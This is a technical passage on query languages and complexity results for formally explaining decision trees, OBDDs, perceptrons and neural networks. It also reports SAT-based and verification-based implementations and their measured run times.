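The construction starts from a CNF formula with three literals per clause and builds a tree whose features are the formula's variables and one new feature cᵢ for each clause Cᵢ. The tree tests c₁, c₂ and so on, and accepts if they are all 1. If it finds cᵢ = 0, it tests the variables of Cᵢ and accepts exactly when they satisfy that clause.

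The partial instance x sets every cᵢ to 1 and leaves the variables undefined, so the tree accepts all its completions. Changing a variable has no effect. Changing cᵢ to 0 sends the input to the test for Cᵢ, so the tree still accepts only if the variables satisfy Cᵢ. A completion is therefore stable exactly when it satisfies all the clauses.

With the three clauses of f, for instance, the assignment (1,1,0,0) gives a stable completion, but (1,0,0,1) does not, because changing c2 to 0 makes the tree test x2 ∨ x3, which is false under that assignment.

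This tree can test all its features in one fixed order, so the result also holds for OBDDs. Arenas and colleagues show that two variables are enough to write ψ if the formula reuses them. Limiting the number of variables in a query therefore does not make FOIL tractable on trees.

### Restricting the formulas

The FOIL paper looks for tractable cases by restricting the formulas and by restricting the models. In the table, "one kind of quantifier" means that the formula uses only "there exists" or only "for all", with no quantifier under a negation.

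| Queries | Decision trees and OBDDs | Perceptrons | Complete OBDDs of bounded width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of quantifier, with Pos and ⊆ | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One kind of quantifier, with Full, AllPos and AllNeg as well | Some queries intractable | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| All of FOIL | Some queries hard for each level | Some queries NP-hard | Polynomial time |

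The first kind of query is easy on trees. Answering it means finding vectors y₁ to yᵣ that satisfy a quantifier-free condition. Since r is fixed, there are only a fixed number of possibilities for which vectors are positive and which subsume which, and the algorithm tries each one. If yᵢ must not be a part of yⱼ, the algorithm chooses a feature where yᵢ has a value and yⱼ has a different entry. There are polynomially many such choices in total.

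For each vector that must be positive, it then fills in the remaining entries by finding a positive leaf of the tree that agrees with the entries already fixed. It leaves the undecided entries of all other vectors undefined. The choices for different positive vectors don't interfere, because a complete vector has no proper extensions that would have to agree with it. Queries that use only "for all" are the negations of queries that use only "there exists", so they take polynomial time too.

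Full can be defined using only "for all" quantifiers, but not using only "there exists". However, SR uses Full in the "if" part of an implication, where its "for all" turns into "there exists". Arenas and colleagues therefore add Full, AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates, so that SR and MinimalSR need only "for all" quantifiers.

The researchers prove that, for any class of models, all the existential queries in this larger family take polynomial time exactly when two problems do. In the first problem, we are given a vector in which some features have fixed values, some must stay undefined and the rest are *open*, and we must decide whether the open features can be filled in so that AllPos holds. The second problem is the same with AllNeg.

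Leaving an open feature undefined never helps, since fixing it can only remove completions. So the first problem is to evaluate the quantified formula "there exist values for the open features such that, for all values of the undefined ones, the model accepts". This is NP-complete on a tree, by the construction with clause selectors.

On a perceptron, we can treat each feature separately. Open features take their best value and undefined features their worst, so the answer is yes exactly when

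Σ wᵢyᵢ over the fixed features + Σ max(0, wᵢ) over the open features + Σ min(0, wᵢ) over the undefined features ≥ t.

The perceptron from earlier has weights (3, 2, −1, 1) and threshold 2. If x1 must stay undefined and the other features are open, the answer is yes, because setting x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 1 guarantees acceptance with a sum of at least 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, whatever x1 is. If x2 must stay undefined too, the guaranteed sum falls to 1 and the answer is no.

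### When the pattern overstates the cost

MinimalSR belongs to the larger family. Some queries in that family are intractable on trees, but MinimalSR takes polynomial time on them because of monotonicity. The pattern of quantifiers does not show this, so it gives only an upper bound on a query's complexity.

The formulas for MinimalSR and MinimumSR have the same quantifiers in the same order and differ only in that the first uses z ⊂ y and the second uses z ≺ y. Both conditions are syntactic and easy to check. But on decision trees, MinimalSR takes polynomial time and MinimumSR is coNP-complete, because monotonicity helps only when every competitor z lies inside y.

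A query can also be hard on perceptrons and easy on trees. Earlier, a biased decision was one that could change if only protected features changed. A model is biased if it makes at least one biased decision:

BiasedModel(u,v) = ∃x BiasedDecision(x,u,v)

Arenas and colleagues prove that this query is NP-hard for perceptrons by a reduction from subset sum, similar to the earlier one for relevant features. To find out whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 8, we use them as the weights of three unprotected features, add a protected feature with weight 1, and set the threshold to 9. The protected feature can change the decision only if the unprotected ones contribute exactly 8, as 3 and 5 do.

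This does not contradict the tractability of the larger family on perceptrons. BiasedDecision uses Match to require that two instances agree on the unprotected features, and the definition of Match contains a "for all", so the query falls outside the family. On a tree, by contrast, we can check every pair of leaves with opposite classes. The model is biased exactly when the paths to at least one such pair agree on every unprotected feature that both paths test.

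### Restricting the models

The other approach allows every FOIL formula but limits the models to narrow diagrams. An OBDD is *complete* if every path tests every feature, and its *width* is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. Arenas and colleagues prove that every fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time on complete OBDDs whose width is at most a fixed constant. Their proof builds on techniques that Florent Capelli and Stefan Mengel developed for quantified Boolean formulas.

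A complete OBDD for f needs a width of only 3. After testing x1 and x2, it has to distinguish three cases: f will certainly accept, f will certainly reject, or the result depends on x3 and x4. It needs three nodes for x3, one for each case, and three for x4.

Narrow diagrams help an algorithm that evaluates a query by reading the features in order. At each feature, the algorithm looks at that entry in every vector of the query and records which node of the diagram each vector has reached and which vectors can still be parts of which others. The number of possible records depends on the diagram's width and the query, but not on the number of features.

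If a vector is existentially quantified, its entries are unknown, so the algorithm keeps the set of all records that some choice of entries could produce. With s possible records, there are at most 2ˢ such sets. A universal quantifier can be written using negation and an existential quantifier, so the algorithm can handle it the same way, with sets in place of records. Each further alternation can increase the number of possibilities exponentially again. This number is constant for a fixed query and width, but it soon becomes too large to be practical.

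The bound on width also excludes many simple classifiers, such as the perceptron that accepts when at least 500 of 1,000 features are 1. After 500 tests, a complete OBDD for it must have a separate node for each count of 1s from 0 to 500, because each count requires a different number of further 1s. Its width is therefore at least 501, whatever the order of the tests, and it grows with the number of features if the rule remains "at least half". The trees in the hardness proofs don't fit the restriction either. They have a separate part for each clause, so many nodes can test the same variable.

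## Query languages that limit quantifier alternation

FOIL cannot express smallest reasons, and some FOIL queries are too hard for a program that makes polynomially many calls to a SAT solver, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Adding the size comparison ⪯ makes smallest reasons expressible, but it leaves the hard queries in the language and may introduce harder ones. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas and colleagues therefore both add ⪯ and restrict the quantifiers.

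Query languages that limit quantifier alternation don't require every query to take polynomial time, since that requirement would exclude queries for smallest reasons unless P = NP. A query is acceptable if a small number of SAT calls can answer it. In *EXPLAINER*, a July 2026 preprint, Arenas and colleagues set the limit at P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. They argue that this limit is reasonable for explanations because tree-based models are often moderate in size, unlike large databases, and SAT solvers have already computed explanations for them.

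Both papers rely on the fact that, for some models, the "for all" over completions can be checked in polynomial time. A query on these models can then have one more quantifier, over arbitrary partial instances, and its evaluation is still in NP or coNP.

### Quantifying over the nodes of a tree

The 2024 paper starts with DT-FOIL, a language for decision trees whose quantifiers range only over the nodes of the tree. Each node corresponds to a partial instance that records the tests on the path to it. The tree for the lending rule f = x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)) has nine nodes, and its five leaves are:

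| Leaf | Class |
|---|---|
| (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) | Negative |
| (1,1,⊥,⊥) | Positive |
| (1,0,0,⊥) | Negative |
| (1,0,1,0) | Negative |
| (1,0,1,1) | Positive |

The predicate Node is true of all nine partial instances, and PosLeaf is true of the two positive leaves. Every quantifier must use one of these predicates as a *guard*, as in ∀y (Node(y) → …) or ∃y (PosLeaf(y) ∧ …). For f, a quantifier therefore ranges over at most nine objects instead of 81. Only formulas built from ⊆ and ⪯ alone may contain unguarded quantifiers, because they take polynomial time to evaluate even without guards.

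One of these syntactic formulas is Cons(x,y) = ∃z (x ⊆ z ∧ y ⊆ z), which is true if x and y don't conflict on any feature. It lets us write AllPos as a statement about leaves:

AllPos(x) = ∀y [Node(y) → ((Leaf(y) ∧ Cons(x,y)) → PosLeaf(y))]

Here Leaf(y) means that y is a node that no other node extends. The formula is true if every leaf that doesn't conflict with x is positive. For x = (1,⊥,1,1), the leaves that don't conflict with x are (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,0,1,1). Both are positive, so AllPos(x) is true.

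This formula expresses the earlier check that deletes branches and looks at the remaining leaves. The new AllPos ranges over a list no longer than the tree, instead of up to 2ⁿ completions. AllNeg works the same way, so SR is also a DT-FOIL formula. If a formula has q guarded quantifiers and the tree has N nodes, there are at most N^q combinations to try, so evaluating a fixed formula takes polynomial time.

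Some queries have to be rewritten to be expressed in DT-FOIL. A feature set is determinant if the values of its features determine the class of every input. The FOIL definition considers every assignment of values to the set, and there may be exponentially many. The DT-FOIL version checks for a positive node, a negative node and an assignment to the set that conflicts with neither. For the set {x1,x2}, the assignment (1,0,⊥,⊥) is compatible with both the positive leaf (1,0,1,1) and the negative leaf (1,0,0,⊥), so the set is not determinant. Finding the assignment requires an unguarded quantifier, which DT-FOIL allows because that part of the formula uses only ⊆.

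The drawback is that formulas can now depend on how the tree is built, not only on the function it computes. For example, the partial instance (1,0,⊥,⊥) is a node of the tree above, but not of a tree for f that tests x3 before x2.

DT-FOIL cannot express smallest reasons unless P = NP, because checking whether a reason is smallest is coNP-complete on trees and every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues therefore define a larger language, Q-DT-FOIL, which allows a block of unguarded quantifiers, either all "there exists" or all "for all", in front of a DT-FOIL formula. We can combine these formulas with "and", "or" and "not", but we can't put further unguarded quantifiers in front of them.

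The earlier formula MinimumSR, which requires that no smaller partial instance z is a sufficient reason, fits in Q-DT-FOIL without changes. In FOIL, its ∀z is followed by a search for a completion that shows z is not sufficient. In Q-DT-FOIL, that search goes through the leaves of the tree, so ∀z is the only unguarded quantifier. To evaluate the formula, we check SR(x,y) directly and use a SAT solver to look for a sufficient reason z with fewer features than y. If SR(x,y) holds and no such z exists, y is a smallest sufficient reason.

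### The three layers of ExplAIner

A circuit or a Horn formula has no leaves to quantify over. The language in the 2026 preprint, ExplAIner, therefore takes AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates and leaves their evaluation to a procedure for the particular kind of model. It has three layers:

| Layer | Formulas | Evaluating a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Any formula over ⊆ and ⪯ | Polynomial time |
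| Quantified | Adds AllPos and AllNeg, "there exists" over partial instances, and "for all" over single features | In NP |
| Top | Combines quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not" | In the Boolean hierarchy, defined below |

The last two bounds hold for any class of models on which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues list decision trees, d-DNNF circuits, 2CNFs and Horn formulas as examples. Perceptrons also meet the condition because we can check their worst completion in linear time.

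The quantified layer contains a restricted "for all" of the form ∀s (Single(s) → φ), where Single(s) means that s defines exactly one feature. With n features there are only 2n such vectors, because each feature can be 0 or 1. This is enough to express *stable* decisions, the positive decisions that would survive a change to any one feature. To ask whether x has a stable completion, we can write

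∃y ∀s (Single(s) → ∃z [x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y) ∧ AllPos(y) ∧ Put(y,s,z) ∧ AllPos(z)]),

where Put(y,s,z) is the syntactic condition that z is y with the value in s written over the old one. The formula has three alternating quantifiers, but the query is in NP. A certificate consists of y and one z for each of the 2n choices of s. In general, c nested quantifiers over single features produce at most (2n)ᶜ cases, which is polynomial for a fixed formula.

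The quantified layer does not allow a "not" in front of a quantifier, because negating "there exists" would give an unrestricted "for all". The top layer allows this negation but no further quantifiers, so unrestricted quantifiers never alternate.

The earlier formula for SR that uses AllPos and AllNeg also works in ExplAIner if AllPos(x) replaces Pos(x) and AllNeg(x) replaces ¬Pos(x). Its only quantifiers are those inside the syntactic predicate Full.

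For smallest reasons, we write the "for all" as a negated "there exists":

MinimumSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ¬∃z [z ≺ y ∧ SR(x,z)]

The part from ∃z onwards is in the quantified layer, and the negation in front of it is in the top layer. The quantifier alternation in the original definition is now hidden inside AllPos and AllNeg.

Relevant features require more care. The direct definition says that there exists a minimal reason w that contains the feature. Since minimality is a "for all" over the parts of w, this puts "there exists" before an unrestricted "for all", which ExplAIner forbids. The preprint avoids this with the characterisation we used earlier, that a feature is relevant if some sufficient reason contains it and stops being sufficient without it:

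Relevant(x,s) = Single(s) ∧ Full(x) ∧ s ⊆ x ∧ ∃w ∃z [SR(x,w) ∧ Add(z,s,w) ∧ ¬SR(x,z)]

Add(z,s,w) means that adding the feature value s to z gives w. For f at (1,1,1,1), taking w = (1,⊥,1,1) and z = (1,⊥,⊥,1) shows that the third feature is relevant. Both quantifiers are now "there exists", so the query is in NP. We could also keep the direct definition and test minimality by dropping one feature at a time, since the quantified layer allows a "for all" over single features.

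A feature is necessary if no sufficient reason omits it:

Necessary(x,s) = Single(s) ∧ Full(x) ∧ s ⊆ x ∧ ¬∃z [SR(x,z) ∧ ¬(s ⊆ z)]

In the preprint's list of formulas, the one for a necessary feature appears to lack the ¬ before ∃z, which contradicts the preprint's definition. Without the negation, the formula is true of a feature when some sufficient reason omits it. For f at (1,1,1,1), it would be true of x2, x3 and x4 and false of x1, the only necessary feature.

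### A fixed number of solver calls

Suppose we want to know whether y is a smallest reason for x and feature s is relevant to the decision. On a decision tree, we first check that y is sufficient. We then use a SAT solver to search for a smaller reason and, in a separate call, for vectors w and z that show s is relevant. The combined answer is yes if y is sufficient, the first search finds nothing, and the second finds such vectors.

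Every ExplAIner query combines a fixed number m of formulas from the quantified layer. Evaluating each formula is in NP, so m calls to an NP oracle are enough. The number m depends on the query and not on the model, so a tree with 2,000 tests needs as many calls as one with 20, although each call involves a larger SAT formula. The calls can run in parallel because none depends on the result of another.

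The *Boolean hierarchy* classifies problems that combine NP questions in this way. Its first level, BH₁, is NP. A problem in BH₂ requires both an NP condition and a coNP condition to hold, so BH₂ is the class DP, which we discussed with minimal reasons. A problem in BH₃ requires a BH₂ condition or a further NP condition to hold. Later levels continue by adding "and a coNP condition" at even levels and "or an NP condition" at odd ones. The whole hierarchy lies inside P^NP, and therefore inside both Σ2 and Π2.

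Arenas and colleagues prove that every fixed ExplAIner query belongs to some level of this hierarchy, and that every level has a query that is hard for it, even on decision trees. A typical complete problem for BH₃ is to decide, given three propositional formulas, whether either the first is satisfiable and the second is not, or the third is satisfiable. The proof turns each formula into a tree with a proposed reason that fails to be smallest exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It then joins the trees into one, using extra features to select among them. The query's parameters specify which tree to examine, and the query combines the three results with the same "and", "or" and "not" as the original problem.

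Q-DT-FOIL has the same upper bound and hardness result, so covering additional models doesn't push ExplAIner's queries beyond the Boolean hierarchy. However, ExplAIner cannot use the nodes of a tree, even when the model is one. It expresses determinant feature sets with an unrestricted "for all" over assignments, which gives only a coNP bound, whereas the DT-FOIL formula can be evaluated in polynomial time.

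### Checking an answer and finding one

A user often has no proposed answer to check and wants the program to find one. This can be much harder, as the following query shows. Let Same(u,x) again mean that u and x define the same features, and consider

Open(x,u,v) = Same(u,x) ∧ ¬∃w [Same(v,w) ∧ x ⊆ w ∧ AllNeg(w)].

The parameter u marks the features whose values we choose, and v marks these together with some features whose values we don't control. An answer x is a choice for which acceptance remains possible whatever values the uncontrolled features take. In the lending example, let u mark x1 and v mark x1 and x2. Then (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) is an answer, because an applicant with a job can get the loan whether or not they own a house. The vector (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) is not an answer.

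We can check a proposed x with one call to an NP oracle, using it to search for a w that makes acceptance impossible. To decide whether an answer exists, we have to put ∃x in front of the formula. We then ask whether there are values for the first group of features such that, for all values of the second, some values of the rest lead to acceptance. On a tree, the last "there exists" is easy because we only need to look for a positive leaf. The remaining two quantifiers, ∃∀, have the form of Σ2.

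Arenas and colleagues prove that this existence question is as hard as any in Σ2, even on trees. They start from the Σ2-complete problem ∃p ∀q α(p,q), where p and q are groups of variables and α is a DNF formula. Their tree has one selector feature for each conjunction in α and tests the selectors in order. At the first selector equal to 0, it tests the variables of the corresponding conjunction and accepts if they satisfy it. If all the selectors are 1, it rejects. For a given choice of p and q, the tree therefore accepts under some setting of the selectors exactly when some conjunction is true.

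A method that could find answers with polynomially many oracle calls could also decide whether answers exist. Σ2 would then lie in P^NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for Q-DT-FOIL.

Smallest reasons don't cause this problem because the whole instance is always a sufficient reason, so we can start with it and look for smaller and smaller ones. The languages OPT-DT-FOIL and OPT-FOIL generalise this method.

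### Minimising over a chosen order

An OPT-FOIL query has the form

min[φ(x), ρ(y,z)].

The formula φ defines what counts as an explanation, and ρ(y,z) means that the user prefers y to z. A vector x is an answer if it satisfies φ and the user prefers no other vector satisfying φ to x. Both φ and ρ can have parameters, such as the instance to explain. φ must come from ExplAIner's quantified layer, and ρ may use only ⊆ and ⪯. OPT-DT-FOIL, the version for decision trees, takes φ from DT-FOIL instead.

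With φ(x) = SR(u,x), the order y ⊂ z gives the minimal reasons for u, and y ≺ z gives the smallest ones.

The restriction on φ keeps the existence question in NP, because adding ∃x to a formula in the quantified layer gives another formula in that layer. It excludes the query Open because Open's negated quantifier appears only in the top layer.

The algorithm first queries the oracle to check whether any vector satisfies φ and, if so, constructs one with the feature-by-feature method described earlier. It then queries the oracle to check whether any vector the user prefers to the current one also satisfies φ. If so, it constructs such a vector and repeats the query. Otherwise, it returns the current vector.

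To find a smallest sufficient reason for f at (1,1,1,1), the algorithm first finds the whole instance, because it leaves a feature undefined only if neither value works. It then searches for a sufficient reason with fewer than four features and finds (1,1,1,⊥), then for one with fewer than three and finds (1,1,⊥,⊥). This is the answer, because no sufficient reason has fewer than two features. In practice, a SAT solver returns a satisfying assignment with every "yes", so each of these steps takes only one call.

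Arenas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ρ, the number of steps is polynomial in n. Without this bound, a user-defined order might lead through a large share of the 3ⁿ partial instances.

This is because rearranging the features everywhere does not change the truth of a formula over ⊆ and ⪯. Suppose (1,0,⊥,⊥) were preferred to (0,1,⊥,⊥) under an order without parameters. Swapping the first two features shows that (0,1,⊥,⊥) would also be preferred to (1,0,⊥,⊥). By transitivity, (1,0,⊥,⊥) would be preferred to itself, which no strict order allows. The same argument works for any rearrangement of the features, since repeating the rearrangement enough times returns every feature to its original place.

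Therefore, no two vectors in the sequence can be rearrangements of each other, so any two must differ in how many 0s, 1s and ⊥s they contain. With 100 features, there are 5,151 combinations of these counts, so the sequence has at most 5,151 vectors. If the order has parameters, the argument only covers rearrangements that leave the parameters unchanged. The bound is then larger, but still polynomial in the number of features for a fixed number of parameters.

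All this requires ρ to be a strict partial order for every number of features, so a program has to be able to check the formula a user writes. The requirement that ρ is transitive and never prefers a vector to itself is a sentence over ⊆ and ⪯. The translation described earlier, which replaces vectors with counts of column patterns, turns that sentence into a statement of Presburger arithmetic about n, the number of features. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so a program can check the statement for all n at once. The 2024 paper gives a double exponential bound on the worst-case time for this check. The preprint gives a triple exponential bound on memory, which becomes double exponential if the number of variables in use at once is limited. Arenas and colleagues don't expect these bounds to matter in practice, because useful orders have short and simple formulas.

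#### What users can ask for

Changing φ and ρ gives many kinds of explanation. To find the fewest changes that reverse a decision on u, we let φ(x) require that x is complete and gets the opposite class, and let ρ rank instances higher when they differ from u in fewer features. For (1,1,1,1), the answer is (0,1,1,1). If we instead require the same class and reverse the ranking, we find the most features that can change without changing the decision. For the rejected applicant (0,1,1,1), the answer is (1,0,0,0), which changes all four features.

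The order can also break ties. To find a smallest reason that avoids the feature value s if possible, we can prefer y to z if y has fewer features, or if they have the same number and only z contains s. The earlier perceptron accepts when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, so all the minimal reasons for accepting the all-ones instance have the same size, and this order selects one without s.

Both papers also define an order that disregards one feature, and their example is gender, which people may not want to use in comparisons. This order removes the feature from both vectors and then compares them with ⊂. The explanation can still include the feature, because including it doesn't affect the comparison. For example, if we disregard x2 for f at (1,1,1,1), the reason {x1,x2} is compared as {x1}, so it ranks ahead of {x1,x3,x4} and is the only answer, even though it contains x2. Someone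 who wants a reason without gender should put that condition in φ.

We can also use φ to look for a second explanation. If we know one reason y₁, we can let φ(x) require that x is sufficient and does not contain y₁. With y₁ = {x1,x2}, minimising over ⊂ gives {x1,x3,x4}. This reason is also minimal among all sufficient reasons, because none of its subsets contains y₁ either.

A query can also find one reason that covers two applicants, by requiring SR(u₁,x) ∧ SR(u₂,x). According to the preprint, the answer need not be minimal for either applicant. This is true if we minimise the number of features. For (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), the smallest common reason is {x1,x3,x4}, although the first applicant also has the shorter reason {x1,x2}. If we minimise over ⊂ instead, the answer is always a minimal reason for both. The applicants share every part of it, so a part that is sufficient for one is sufficient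 for the other.

### What the restrictions exclude

The restrictions exclude queries that need alternating unrestricted quantifiers. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, OPT-FOIL is strictly less expressive than ExplAIner, which is strictly less expressive than first-order logic with the same four predicates. For example, ExplAIner can check an answer to Open, but under this assumption it cannot express that an answer exists.

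Sometimes we can avoid a forbidden alternation by running two queries in sequence. Suppose we want to know whether a feature value s appears in some smallest reason for x. The direct formula, ∃w (MinimumSR(x,w) ∧ s ⊆ w), has a forbidden alternation. Instead, we can first use OPT-FOIL to compute any smallest reason y, and then evaluate ∃w (SR(x,w) ∧ s ⊆ w ∧ w ⪯ y), where y only bounds the size of w. A SAT solver can handle both steps.

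None of these languages can count completions. Their queries return partial instances or a yes-or-no answer, so they cannot output a probability or a SHAP score. The languages cannot express this count even for d-DNNF circuits, where counting the completions that a circuit accepts takes polynomial time.

Neural networks don't satisfy the assumption about AllPos and AllNeg, since both checks are coNP-complete for them. A formula in the quantified layer can then be as hard as any problem in Σ2, and the query for a sufficient reason of limited size is an example. CNF formulas allow a fast check for AllPos but not for AllNeg, and Arenas and colleagues point out that queries on them that use only AllPos stay in the Boolean hierarchy. One such query finds the fewest changes that reverse a decision. It applies AllPos only to complete inputs, which can be checked by running the model once, so its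 bound also holds for neural networks.

Finally, all the languages assume two classes and binary features, and both papers leave richer inputs and outputs to future work. We can encode a number such as age with binary features like "over 30" and "over 40", but AllPos also covers impossible applicants who are over 40 but not over 30. As with the one-hot encodings earlier, we can exclude them by changing the model so that impossible inputs never count against a reason. ExplAIner's bounds then apply only if AllPos and AllNeg still take polynomial time on the changed model.

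## What implementations have computed, and how fast

### A prototype for queries with one kind of quantifier

In 2021, Arenas and colleagues built a prototype for FOIL that evaluates queries whose quantifiers are all "there exists" or all "for all", such as whether the bank could ever lend to a married person without children. SR is not one of these queries.

To test its speed, the researchers trained 24 decision trees on random data, with 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. They generated 60 random queries with one to four quantified variables and ran each query five times on every tree. The average time was 0.213 seconds, and no query took more than 2.5 seconds, even on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory. The number of features affected the time most.

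Random queries measure speed but not usefulness, so the researchers also wrote 20 queries by hand for trees that predict students' grades. One checks whether the tree predicts good grades for any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet access at home. These queries took less than a second on trees with up to 400 leaves.

The student data include numbers such as age, which FOIL does not allow, so the program converts them into binary features. Suppose a tree tests only whether age is at most 16 and whether it is at most 24. The query about students aged 18 or under separates 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, which the tree cannot do. The program therefore combines the thresholds of the tree and the query, giving four intervals: up to 16, over 16 and up to 18, over 18 and up to 24, and over 24. Each interval gets a binary feature that is 1 if the age lies in it.

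A naive conversion can make the tree exponentially larger. A threshold in the middle of the range has several intervals on either side, so a tree of binary tests may need a copy of the same subtree for each interval, and further numerical tests multiply the copies. The program avoids this by producing an FBDD, where branches can merge. Arenas and colleagues prove that their algorithm still works on the resulting FBDD.

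### Smallest reasons with a SAT solver

The 2024 program for the decision-tree languages can also find smallest sufficient reasons. Arenas and colleagues translate the query into a CNF formula that any standard SAT solver can read.

Suppose we want a reason y for accepting (1,1,1,1), using the tree for f. For each feature i, the formula has one variable for each possible value of yᵢ (0, 1 or ⊥), and clauses that make exactly one of these variables true. Since y must be contained in the instance, no yᵢ can be 0.

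The "for all" over completions becomes a set of clauses about the tree. Each node gets a variable that must be true if some completion of y reaches the node. The root is always reachable. If a node that tests feature i is reachable, its 1-branch is reachable unless yᵢ = 0, and its 0-branch is reachable unless yᵢ = 1. The last clauses require every negative leaf to be unreachable.

In the tree for f, x1 = 0 leads to a negative leaf, so y must include x1 = 1. The test of x2 is then reachable. If y leaves x2 undefined, the test of x3 is reachable too, and its negative leaf forces y to include x3 = 1. The test of x4 then forces x4 = 1 in the same way. The clauses therefore allow exactly the five sufficient reasons we found at the start.

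To compare sizes, the formula uses further variables that keep a running count of the defined features. These variables grow in number with the square of the number of features, so for an image with 784 pixels, the counting part of the formula can be much larger than the part that describes the tree. The program then looks for smaller and smaller reasons, as described earlier.

To negate SR(x,z), the program stores the clauses that give each feature of z exactly one value separately and negates only the others. If it negated them all, the solver could satisfy the formula with a "z" that is not a partial instance. For a query that begins with "for all", the program searches for a counterexample and reverses the solver's answer.

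Arenas and colleagues timed the program on trees trained on random vectors with random labels, so they could freely vary tree size and the number of features. Queries took on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features, even though finding a smallest reason is NP-hard. The time to find a minimal reason depended strongly on tree size, while the time to find the most features that can change without changing the decision seemed to depend only on the number of features.

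They also trained trees with 500 leaves on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after turning every pixel black or white. Each tree decides whether an image shows one particular digit. For an image of a 1, the smallest sufficient reason is a slanted stripe of white pixels and some black pixels around it, roughly what a person would point to.

Other queries showed that adding a single white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification, while flipping every pixel in an image of an 8 did not. For the tree that recognises 1s, a set of pixels around the centre determines the class of every image, so one could crop the borders.

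The program handles every query in the paper but does not fully support either Q-DT-FOIL or OPT-DT-FOIL. The general method for evaluating formulas built from ⊆ and ⪯ is impractical, and Arenas and colleagues know of no efficient way to translate all of these formulas into SAT clauses. They wrote efficient translations by hand for the formulas they needed, such as Cons, but a new formula may need a new translation. Users also have to define their queries before compiling the program.

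The researchers suggest speeding up the program with incremental SAT solving, which reuses work from earlier calls. This suits a search where each formula differs from the last mainly in the size it requires.

### Using smaller networks to explain larger ones

On neural networks, the deletion algorithm needs a coNP-complete check for every feature. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues sped it up by running most of the checks on smaller versions of the network. The reasons they compute only have to hold when each free feature stays within a small distance of its original value. They look for minimal reasons rather than smallest ones, so each check has a single "for all" with no "there exists" before it.

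The method shrinks the network by removing hidden units and replacing their effect on the next layer with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, a unit's output might stay between 0.98 and 1 for every input under consideration. If the next layer multiplies this output by 3, the method can delete the unit and add the range from 2.94 to 3 instead. The smaller network then gives each class a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. As in the earlier check with ranges, the reason is sufficient if the predicted class's range lies above all the others.

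If the ranges overlap, the method takes a counterexample from the smaller network and runs the original network on it. If the original network also changes its class, the feature has to stay in the reason. Otherwise, the method restores some hidden units and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time, up to the full network if necessary.

In the earlier example with three inputs, the third feature alone is a sufficient reason for classifying (0,1,1) as class 2. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the method on this network with a simplified rule for merging units. Merging all three hidden units gives scores of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, which overlap. Merging only two gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, and this shows that the reason is sufficient.

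They tested the method on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 units each. The other two networks have two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by fully connected layers. The table compares the method with running every check on the full network. The sizes given for the reasons are averages, with both methods stopped after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

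| Images | Pixels | Average time, full network | Average time, smaller networks | Reason size, full network | Reason size, smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

An appendix table lists 101.7 pixels for GTSRB instead of 230.6. This is probably a mistake, because 101.7 is also the standard deviation of the sizes for the full network.

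Even with the faster method, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average. The method drops a pixel only after proving it unnecessary, so if a run stops early, its reason is still sufficient, though it may not be minimal. The same is true if the verifier can neither prove a pixel unnecessary nor find a counterexample, because the method then keeps the pixel.

The time savings come from fast early checks. For traffic signs, a check took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the hidden units and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Staying at 10% throughout does not work well, because the ranges are too wide to rule out many pixels. On MNIST, the average reason at 10% contained 507 pixels.

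In practice, the order of deletion also affects the size of the reasons. Bassan and colleagues first try to drop the pixels to which the network's output is least sensitive. In one MNIST experiment, this gave reasons averaging 153 pixels, compared with 231 when the method went through the image in order.

These guarantees cover only tiny changes. Each free pixel could change by at most 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, and by at most 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was less robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps from black to white. On MNIST, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average size of a reason from 59 to 219 pixels.

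The researchers also tested Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient reasons without proving that they are sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but on each of the three datasets, at most 25% of the reasons either method found were sufficient.

In another experiment, Bassan and colleagues explained a navigation network for aircraft. Its output is a number, so a reason has to keep the output within a fixed distance of its original value. Their method took 36 seconds on average, whereas earlier work had reported 8,815 seconds for the same architecture. The earlier figure came from a different program, so the smaller networks may not account for the whole difference. They acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, which limits their method too.

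### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid searching for a reason by training a network to output one with each prediction. The network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason.

During training, the network processes each example twice. The first time, it receives the original input and produces a prediction and a reason. The second time, it receives the same values for the features in the reason and different values for the rest. Training penalises wrong predictions, changes of class between the two runs, and long reasons.

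The replacement values can come from a fixed baseline, a random distribution or an *adversarial attack*, which searches for small changes that push the network towards a different class. Using attacks that could change each free feature by up to 0.12, Bassan and colleagues trained three image classifiers, including two versions of ResNet, a widely used type of image network:

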